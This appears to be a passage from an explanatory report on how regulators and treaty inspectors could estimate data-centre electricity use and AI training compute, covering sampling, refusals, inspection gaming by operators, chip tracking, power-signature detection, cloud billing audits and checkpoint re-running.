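A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a high response. In the first round of EU reporting, in 2024, 770 data centres submitted data, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). That was 35% of an estimated 2,199. Six member states supplied no usable data. These are the figures for the EU and for the seven countries with the most data centres:

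| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share | Reporting sites above 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 55 |

The 35% isn't a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the estimated 2,199 sites are above the 500 kW threshold for compulsory reporting. The estimate came mainly from an online directory that operators join voluntarily, supplemented by national associations and other sources, and the directory may omit some sites. Some operators submitted late or had trouble uploading data. Others rent space to several clients and may not have had complete figures, or permission to share them. The response rate may therefore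 improve in later rounds.

The Commission's report argues that a sample of about one in three sites still gives valuable insights. That may be true for typical cooling efficiency, but using the sample to estimate a total is risky. Germany has an estimated 21% of the sites but provided 44% of the responses, while Ireland and Sweden together have 10% of the sites and provided 3% of the responses. Of the 25 sites that reported in those two countries, 24% were above 10 MW, compared with 7% in Germany. Multiplying the EU responses by 2,199/770, the ratio of estimated sites to responses, would therefore probably undercount large sites. Weighting each country separately would help, but the sites that reported could still differ from others in the same country.

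Texas had a similar problem when it surveyed companies about water, electricity demand and on-site generation. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, reported from a legislative hearing that fewer than a third of the companies responded. The state received answers from 28 companies, covering 92 sites. The number of companies surveyed is unclear, but "fewer than a third" implies at least 85.

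Texas law also requires companies to complete water-use surveys, and hundreds of data centres failed to do so over five years. Martinez and Ford (2026), in *Texas’ crackdown on data centers exposes limits of state law*, report that the maximum fine is $500 and that state officials didn't know whether any data centre had been fined. If completing the Texas survey cost as much as completing EIA's proposed form, about $830 a return, paying the fine would be cheaper than answering.

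These surveys asked only for declarations, and a missing declaration does less harm than a refused audit. If inspectors can enter the site, the checker can replace the missing declaration with a satellite prediction, which makes the estimate less precise but keeps it unbiased. If the operator refuses entry, the checker can't measure the residual.

Let r be the share of sites whose operators would refuse. The true average residual is (1 − r) times the average at sites that admit inspectors plus r times the average at sites that don't. Inspectors see only the first group, so their error is

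error in the average residual = r × (average where admitted − average where refused)

Suppose 20% of the smaller sites in the invented survey would refuse inspection, and that these sites used an average of 40 GWh more than they declared, while sites that admit inspectors used an average of 3 GWh more. The error is 0.2 × (3 − 40), or −7.4 GWh per site, which makes the national estimate about 10 TWh too low. The refusals reduce the number of completed audits from 68 to 54, which raises the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.7 TWh.

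To find the worst case, the checker can assume that each refusing site used anywhere from zero to the most its cooling equipment would allow. Suppose the 1,360 smaller sites declare 132 TWh and could have used at most 300 TWh, with refusals spread evenly across them. The 20% that refuse could then have used between 0 and 60 TWh. Adding the other smaller sites and the largest sites' 60 TWh gives a national total between 169 and 229 TWh, before sampling error. That range is about as wide as the 95% interval from satellite predictions without any declarations.

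If the checker assumes that refusing sites used at least what they declared, the lower limit rises to 195 TWh. That assumption may be reasonable where operators want to hide consumption, but some could have overstated it to secure a larger grid connection. If 65% of operators refused, the share that didn't report in the EU, the range would be 108 to 303 TWh, which is too wide to be useful.

The regulator can remove the bias by taking legal action against only a random sample of the operators that refuse. Suppose 14 of the 68 operators refuse, and the regulator picks seven of them by lottery and gets court orders to inspect their sites. Each of the seven results then counts twice, once for itself and once for a refusing site that the regulator didn't pursue. If their average residual is 40 GWh, the estimated correction rises from 4.1 to 14.4 TWh, close to the true 14.1 TWh. The standard error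 rises to about 3.6 TWh because the sample now includes the large residuals that refusals had hidden.

This only works if inspectors get into all seven sites. If some operators still refuse, the checker has to use the worst-case range for the sites they represent. To encourage operators to cooperate, a regulator could also assume that any site it can't enter used the most energy its cooling equipment allows, and charge fees or count consumption on that basis.

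### Who chooses the site

Companies in EIA's 2026 pilots choose which site to report, according to *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. EIA didn't answer questions about whether it had set rules for that choice. The 196 companies operate 1,066 data centres in the pilot regions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which relied on a Texas newspaper report. If each company reported one site, the pilots would cover 18% of those data centres.

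Letting a company choose the site does little harm in a test of the questionnaire. Kearney reports that EIA's administrator expects the pilots to produce a "patchwork quilt" of knowledge before the main survey. But a company may well choose its newest or most efficient site, or the one with the best meters, and such sites can't represent the others.

If operators choose which sites are audited, a biased estimate can look precise. Suppose every operator in the invented survey has five smaller sites. One site's declaration is accurate apart from ordinary mistakes, and the other four are each 20 GWh too low. If operators send inspectors to the accurate site, the audits reveal none of the missing electricity, which averages 16 GWh per site. The estimate is about 22 TWh too low, but its standard error is still about 2.4 TWh. Because the checker doesn't know why operators chose the audited sites,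 in the worst case the unaudited ones could have used anything from nothing to their full capacity.

EIA could easily fix this by numbering each company's sites and drawing one by lottery. If a company had 20 data centres, each would have a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn, so EIA would count the chosen site's figure 20 times. The agency already follows this principle in its survey of commercial buildings. In the questions and answers for the 2018 survey, EIA told owners: "For the results to be valid, another building cannot be substituted for yours." That survey is also voluntary, so owners can refuse, but they can't send EIA to a different building.

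Operators may also suspect that the regulator manipulates the lottery, for example to spare a favoured company. A verifiable draw can rule this out while keeping the selected sites secret until the visits:

1. The regulator fixes the numbered list, each site's chance of selection and a long secret number, then publishes a hash of all three. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the originals.
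2. Officials roll dice in public. A published computer program combines the dice with the secret number to select the sites. Only the regulator can run it, because nobody else has the secret number.
3. After the visits, the regulator reveals the secret number and gives independent auditors the list. They check the hash and repeat the draw.

The regulator can't choose a convenient secret number because it doesn't yet know how the dice will fall. The procedure also prevents officials from quietly removing a site from the list after the draw. But it can't show whether the list was complete to begin with.

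### Load that changes during the inspection

An inspection can change what inspectors measure. Suppose they record each site's electricity use during an announced week and multiply it by 52. If all operators under-declare their use by 20% and cut their load by 20% during the visit, the audited values will match the false declarations apart from ordinary mistakes. The estimate for the smaller sites is then 109 TWh instead of the true 136 TWh, and the standard error is again about 2.4 TWh.

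In the worst case, inspectors learn little about the rest of the year from one week's reading. A site with enough cooling to use 220 GWh a year could use 1.5 GWh in the inspected week and still use about 217 GWh over the year. An operator with several sites can lower the reading without stopping work by moving computing jobs to a site that inspectors aren't visiting. The estimate then falls even though national consumption stays the same.

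An operator can cut its power use within a few minutes, so short notice helps only if it is shorter than that. Even an unannounced visit gives the operator some time while inspectors pass through security. Inspectors should therefore use records that the operator can't change after learning of a visit, such as the utility's bills for the previous year. For on-site gas turbines, inspectors can compare the operator's meter readings with the gas supplier's invoices.

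If the regulator has to take its own measurements, it could install a sealed meter at every site and randomly choose which weeks to check only after they have ended. An operator that wanted to deceive the regulator would then have to keep it up all year. But meters at 1,400 sites would cost much more than visits to 108, and the regulator would hardly need a sample if it had year-round readings from every site.

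### A regulator at home and a treaty partner abroad

A domestic regulator can ask parliament for the powers it lacks. It could make a grid connection conditional on registration, obtain bills directly from utilities, and seek a court order when an operator refuses entry. Companies can challenge these powers, as cryptocurrency miners did when the US Energy Information Administration tried to survey them in 2024, but courts can settle the dispute.

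An inspector from another country has only the rights that the treaty grants. The host government may own some of the data centres, control the utilities and issue the building permits. It could then remove a site from several official lists, and capture-recapture using two of those lists would not reveal the missing site. Foreign inspectors need at least one source that the host doesn't control, such as satellite images or the records of foreign chip makers.

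*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified government projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels. But under its proposal, only each country's own authorities would get complete sales records, while international inspectors might see limited samples. Inspectors could use those samples to estimate the error in the declared number of chips if the records were drawn at random, but not if the host government picked them.

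Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. They consider tracking new chips feasible because production is concentrated. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less reliable supplement to other methods, including devices attached to AI chips, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers. A treaty could introduce interviews and whistleblower programmes with little preparation, but the technical methods need more research before they would be hard to evade. If a whistleblower reveals a site that is not on any list, inspectors should add it to the take-all stratum, not the random sample.

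Refusals are harder to handle under a treaty because no court can order entry. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Governments may accept this rule only if they can exempt some military or intelligence sites.

The wording of an exemption determines how much electricity a government could hide. Suppose a treaty lets a government exclude 5% of the smaller sites in the invented survey, or 68 sites. If each had typical cooling capacity, enough for about 220 GWh a year, together they could use up to 15 TWh a year. But the government would choose the sites, and if it picked ones that could each use 1,000 GWh, the maximum would be 68 TWh. Limiting the exempt sites' combined capacity to 1,000 MW would keep the maximum below 9 TWh, provided inspectors could verify that capacity from outside.

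## Can an energy total be turned into a training-compute total?

An electricity total gives only a rough upper limit on training compute. Even with an exact figure for a site's electricity use, a checker still has to estimate how many chips it powered, how fast they ran, how much of their work was training and which developers rented them. Plausible assumptions give compute estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten, even before considering what the chips were doing. Inspectors could narrow that range considerably by sampling jobs or billing records inside the data centre.

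### From electricity to operations

Suppose a site used 1 TWh in a year, all of it for AI, and had a PUE of 1.2. Its AI chips share the IT power with processors, memory and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates from the specifications of an Nvidia server that the IT equipment as a whole draws 1.74 times as much power as the AI chips alone. If the chips are H100s, each draws up to 700 W and has a top speed of 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10^12 FLOP) with 16-bit numbers. The conversion is

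operations = facility energy / (PUE × overhead × power per chip) × 3,600 × top speed × utilisation

where the energy is in watt-hours and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 40% utilisation, it gives about 10^27 FLOP:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT energy | 1 TWh / 1.2 | 0.83 TWh |
| Energy used by the AI chips | 0.83 TWh / 1.74 | 0.48 TWh |
| Chip-hours | 0.48 TWh / 700 W | 684 million |
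| Operations at top speed | 684 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 2.4 × 10^27 × 0.4 | 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 684 million of them correspond to about 78,000 chips running all year.

### How the errors multiply

Utilisation is the most uncertain factor. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main training run on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, the article assumes 5% to 20% and its appendix assumes 1% to 10%.

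The compute estimate also depends on whether training used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a checker who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues call 16 bits the industry standard, at least publicly, while Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8 bits.

PUE has a smaller effect. Google's average is 1.09, and Epoch AI cites an average of 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, for data centres of 30 MW or more. The type of chip can change the result by nearly half. Nvidia's older A100 has a top speed of 312 teraFLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and draws up to 400 W, so it performs fewer operations for the same energy. In this table, one factor changes at a time:

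| Factor | Range | Operations from 1 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.44 to 1.09 | 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Length of numbers | 16 bits or 8 bits | 1.0 or 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Chip | A100 or H100 | 0.5 or 1.0 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI gives no range for the overhead of 1.74, but a value 10% higher would lower the result by 9%.

The factors are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. A100s at 20% utilisation with a PUE of 1.44 would perform 0.22 × 10^27 operations. H100s using 8-bit numbers at 60% utilisation with a PUE of 1.09 would perform 3.2 × 10^27, or 14 times as many.

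All the factors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the standard errors of a sum:

combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))

Here f is the factor between the midpoint of a range on a logarithmic scale and either end. It is 1.73 for utilisation, 1.41 for the length of numbers, 1.35 for the chip and 1.15 for PUE. The combined factor is 2.1. If each range were a 90% interval, we could be 90% confident that the site performed between 0.4 × 10^27 and 1.8 × 10^27 operations.

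Knowing the chips and the number format would reduce the combined factor to 1.76. Also metering the IT equipment separately, so that PUE no longer mattered, would reduce it only slightly further, to 1.73. Inspectors who already have a reasonable electricity figure would therefore gain almost nothing from a better one and should spend their time on utilisation.

A power meter on each chip wouldn't settle the matter either. The energy a chip uses is

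chip energy = energy per operation × operations + idle energy

and the energy per operation isn't constant. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an A100 that was multiplying tables of numbers. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit numbers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers with unfavourable values, a 25-fold spread. With 16-bit numbers alone, it still varied by a factor of two. The 1 TWh example implicitly assumes about 1.8 picojoules on an H100.

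From these measurements, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computing a power record would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do at top speed in the declared number format, which is possible because other formats are faster. With the strictest extra conditions, which include re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. Both figures are upper bounds from a single GPU, so the amount an operator could actually run may be lower.

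### Training, serving users and renting to others

A satellite image can't show whether chips were training a model or answering users' questions, because both turn electricity into heat in the same way. But training does leave a pattern in the power draw, because about once a second the chips switch between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power.

A fast power meter could probably detect this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method on simulated data. With at least two readings a second and five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it, and nobody has tried it on measurements from a real facility with many GPUs. A satellite takes one picture every few days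 at best, too rarely to catch the pattern, and the water in a cooling system would smooth out changes that last a second.

Sensors closer to the chips can gather more detail. According to Kimpson and colleagues, a clamp around a GPU's power cables, taking 10 million readings a second, could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of this kind from Nvidia's H200 chips.

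Without such sensors, a checker has to guess the training share from company accounts. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their spending when they went public. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

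Serving users takes up much of the remaining capacity. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving users that year, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports, so research took 60% of the total. Final training runs might therefore take between 5% (half of 9.6%) and 14% (60% of 22.6%) of a developer's computing. A site with the average mix would then have used 0.5 to 1.3 × 10^26 of its 9.7 × 10^26 operations for final training runs.

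That calculation is crude. It mixes figures from different companies and years, and it assumes every dollar buys the same number of operations, although experiments usually use chips less efficiently than a final run. An individual site may also do only training, or none at all.

It can also be hard to tell which developer used a site's computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's analysts often can't find out who uses a site, or what share each customer has, because the contracts are secret. Two tenants can also have servers in the same hall, cooled by the same towers.

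Epoch AI has nevertheless estimated how much computing capacity five developers were using in December 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of H100s:

| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
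| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide capacity among the labs, cloud customers and other products. The estimates also rely on developers' statements where these exist. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. A checker could hardly use Epoch AI's OpenAI figure to test what OpenAI declares, since OpenAI supplied the main input.

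A checker also cannot assume that the unexplained capacity belongs to the best-known developers. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading five labs together probably used less than half.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

Developers don't start from electricity when they calculate a model's training compute. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) describe two methods. The hardware-based method is the last part of the conversion above:

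C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the top speed of each chip and U is the utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many language models, this is approximately

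C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in all. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

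This shortcut is surprisingly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. It needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model had a trillion parameters but used only 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of 20.

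Erben and colleagues report that the two methods give similar results when a developer discloses all the inputs, and differ by at most a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of them. They suggest that regulators ask for both and treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold would catch only gross errors. The developer supplies the inputs to both calculations, so the comparison can't detect fraudulent reports, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

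The methods can also give different totals because they count different operations. During training, chips need intermediate results from the prediction step when they adjust the parameters. Storing these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Repeating the whole prediction step once would raise the count by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight. *Hardware FLOP* include the repeated operations, while *model FLOP* exclude them.

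Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP while its chips execute 1.5 × 10^25, and recomputation accounts for the difference. The declaration could be correct under the Commission's guidelines, because developers don't have to count recomputation. But an inspector who took the audited value from counters on the chips would find 50% more than the developer declared, which exceeds the EU's 30% margin. If every developer in a sample recomputed this much, the difference estimator would wrongly raise an accurate total by 50%.

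Other counting rules make training compute differ from the total work the chips did. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computing for all 100. It doesn't count failed experiments, safety evaluations or the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers, though all of these use electricity. Inspectors would have to classify each job by these rules before they could compare its operations with a declared total.

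### Sampling jobs and chip-hours

In the electricity survey, inspectors selected whole sites. For training compute, they need to select something smaller, because utilisation, purpose and customer all vary within a building. The unit could be a job (one program running on a group of chips), a chip-hour or one customer's monthly bill, and the estimators would stay the same.

A modest sample would greatly reduce the uncertainty about utilisation. Suppose the operator of the 1 TWh site has a complete list of jobs, all of equal size, and inspectors pick 50 at random. From the job logs, they find an average utilisation of 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between jobs. The standard error of the average is 10/√50, or 1.4 points. The site's 684 million chip-hours then correspond to 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a standard error of about 4%. With the general utilisation range of 20%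 to 60%, the highest estimate was three times the lowest.

Real jobs vary widely in size, and a single training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inspectors should examine all the largest jobs and sample the rest, as they do with sites. They should also check what the logged utilisation figures include. If the software counted recomputation in every job and this raised the readings by a third, a larger sample would not correct the error.

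Random chip-hours are better for finding out what the chips were used for. Inspectors could number every chip in every hour of the year and draw 400 of the 684 million combinations. If 30% of them belonged to training jobs, the standard error of that share would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The same sample would probably include at least one chip-hour from an undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, such a run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 1% of the total, so the chance that at least one of the 400 draws comes from it is 1 − 0.99^400, or 98%. Inspectors would still have to recognise that chip-hour as training for an undeclared model.

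For that, they need a trustworthy record of what each chip did. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for producing one. As Erben and colleagues describe it, AI chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and governments would track the chips through the supply chain. Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than all of them. The proposal has influenced much of the later work on verification, but Erben and colleagues consider the technology unavailable and note that it would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

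Ordinary logs already exist, but the operator controls them and they are very large. With 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for a whole run instead of a log from every chip. Inspectors could also reduce the volume by drawing logs at random, which would let them see the original records behind the averages.

Proposals for enforcing US export controls already include random selection of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips at a site. It also recommends testing whether the equipment works, since US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had put real serial numbers on dummy servers. These checks establish where a chip is, but not what it calculated in the past.

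### Auditing cloud companies' records

A cloud company knows which customers rented which chips because it bills them. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" that use this information. The company would collect its billing records and its logs of which chips it allocated to whom. For each customer, it would multiply the number of chips by the seconds they were active, their top speed and their utilisation. It would check the sum against the total hours it had billed and report the results twice a year to the US government or an accredited auditor.

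These audits come closer than any other near-term method to attributing computing to a developer, but the cloud company does all the calculations itself. It may not know its customers' utilisation, and would then use a default value or infer one from power readings. A developer may also rent from several cloud companies, so regulators would need to combine the companies' reports. A company like Google is both the cloud provider and the developer, which makes its records less independent.

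Random audits could address the first of these. In an invented example, a cloud company reports on 100 large AI customers every month, which gives 1,200 customer-months a year. The reports add up to 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Auditors draw 60 customer-months by lottery and recalculate each from the original allocation logs and, with the customer's permission, its utilisation records. They find 4 × 10^22 FLOP more than reported on average, with a spread of 1.6 × 10^23. The correction is

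1,200 × 4 × 10^22 = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

and its standard error is

1,200 × (1.6 × 10^23 / √60) × √(1 − 60/1,200) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimated total is therefore 1.01 × 10^27 FLOP, with a standard error of 2.4%. The correction is twice its standard error, which is enough to reject the reported total at the 5% level.

This total still covers everything the customers did. Billing records can suggest which work was training, because few other jobs need tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks. But Erben and colleagues point out that such records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. They also point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would depend on foreign governments or voluntary cooperation to get the records.

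### Checking that the declared work fills the available time

Compute accounting means checking whether declared uses add up to all the compute a set of chips could have delivered or did deliver. If they do, the operator had no compute left for a large undeclared job. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with off-chip sensors, such as power meters that inspectors install and protect against tampering.

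The simplest way is to count the hours during which the chips were active and calculate how many of them the declared work needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (top speed per hour × utilisation)

The checker assumes a high utilisation to leave as little room as possible for undeclared work, but this can make an honest operator appear to have unexplained chip-hours. Suppose the operator of the 1 TWh site truthfully declares all 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP, performed at 40% utilisation, but the checker assumes that a competent operator would reach 50%. The declared work then accounts for only 547 million of the 684 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, the other 137 million would be enough for 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 training runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25.

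Baker and colleagues suggest that the checker could help operators reach the assumed utilisation, perhaps with compensation. Alternatively, inspectors could measure utilisation on a random sample of jobs and replace the general assumption with an estimate for that site, including its margin of error.

A checker can also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and compare this estimate with the declared operations plus an allowance for recomputation. This works better for serving users than for training, because serving normally involves no recomputation. The checker could forbid recomputation during training, but that would make the chips less efficient. The checker also needs to know the energy per operation, which varied by a factor of two on the A100 even with a fixed number format.

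The third approach compares the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. The checker would find the expected pattern by running the job on similar chips or simulating it. The methods for detecting training from power readings are early versions of this, although recognising training in general is easier than confirming one particular job.

More detailed measurement costs more. A few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, but measuring each chip precisely could mean altering thousands of servers. As a compromise, a regulator could put ordinary meters on every rack and detailed sensors on a random sample of racks. The ordinary meters would supply auxiliary data for the whole site, and the sampled racks would supply audited values for correcting the estimate. The regulator would have to move the detailed sensors from time to time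 without warning, because an operator that knew which racks had them could treat those racks differently.

### Re-running part of the declared work

Sensors and bills measure how much work the chips did. To confirm that a training job was what the developer declared, inspectors could repeat part of it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Inspectors would start from one checkpoint, run the declared program on the declared data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

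Re-running a small part of the training is feasible. If a run of 10^25 FLOP were divided into 1,000 equal segments, re-running ten of them would take 10^23 FLOP, or about three days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Inspectors could count the operations in each re-run segment and use the difference estimator to correct the developer's total for the run.

Ten segments would be enough to measure an error that affects the whole run, such as a wrong parameter count, but they would be much less useful if only some segments were false. If 50 of the 1,000 segments were false, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them only 40% of the time. Inspectors would need to sample about 57 segments to raise that to 95%.

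Re-running declared work cannot detect work that the developer left out of its declaration, so inspectors also need compute accounting to check whether the chips had time for anything else. Even when the declaration is accurate, rounding differences can make the results of a re-run differ slightly from the original, so inspectors have to allow for small mismatches. Baker and colleagues list reliable tests of the submitted code and data as an unsolved problem.

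### What a regulator could use now

Each kind of evidence could contribute something different to a model-assisted estimate:

| Evidence | Possible role | What it still lacks | What the checker would have to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site electricity totals | Auxiliary data for every site | Utilisation, purpose and customer | Each site's consumption |
| Cloud billing and allocation records | Auxiliary data for every customer and month | Measured utilisation, and a way to combine several providers' records | Who rented how many chips |
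| Job logs | Audited utilisation and purpose for sampled jobs | Protection against alteration | What each job did and when |
| Off-chip sensors | Auxiliary data for every rack, or audited values for sampled racks | Tested sensors, secure enclosures and accurate models of power use | Power patterns, which can reveal details of a model |
| Partial re-running | Audited operations for sampled segments | Computers that both sides trust | The model, its code and its training data |

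Public information about models might also serve as auxiliary data. More training compute generally makes a language model better at predicting text, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate compute from test results. Every released model would then have a compute estimate, much as every forest plot has a satellite reading. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so the relation between test results and compute would change over time, and regulators would need new audits to correct it.

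Billing records are the most practical starting point. Avellar and Grunewald selected methods that a government could introduce within about a year, and they rate provisioning audits as new, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. A regulator could combine the bills with job logs from a random sample if it had legal access to both. This would be good enough to find honest mistakes and careless reporting, but weaker against a company that falsified its bills and logs consistently.

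The methods that rely less on the company's own records need more development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most approaches it reviews will take years of research, and calls the trusted computers needed for re-running "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list the sensor hardware, how to protect it and how to interpret its readings as open problems.

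Confidentiality is easier to protect in domestic inspections than between rival countries. Chip-hours and average utilisation reveal relatively little, which is one reason Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method to regulators. The architecture-based method requires the model's size and the amount of training data, which many developers keep secret. Re-running requires the model itself. A domestic inspector could do that work on the developer's premises and take away only the number of operations. Under a treaty, the developer's government would worry that the inspectors' computers might copy the model, while the inspectors would worry that the developer's computers might give false results. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small clusters that both governments can inspect and guard, but nobody has built one yet.
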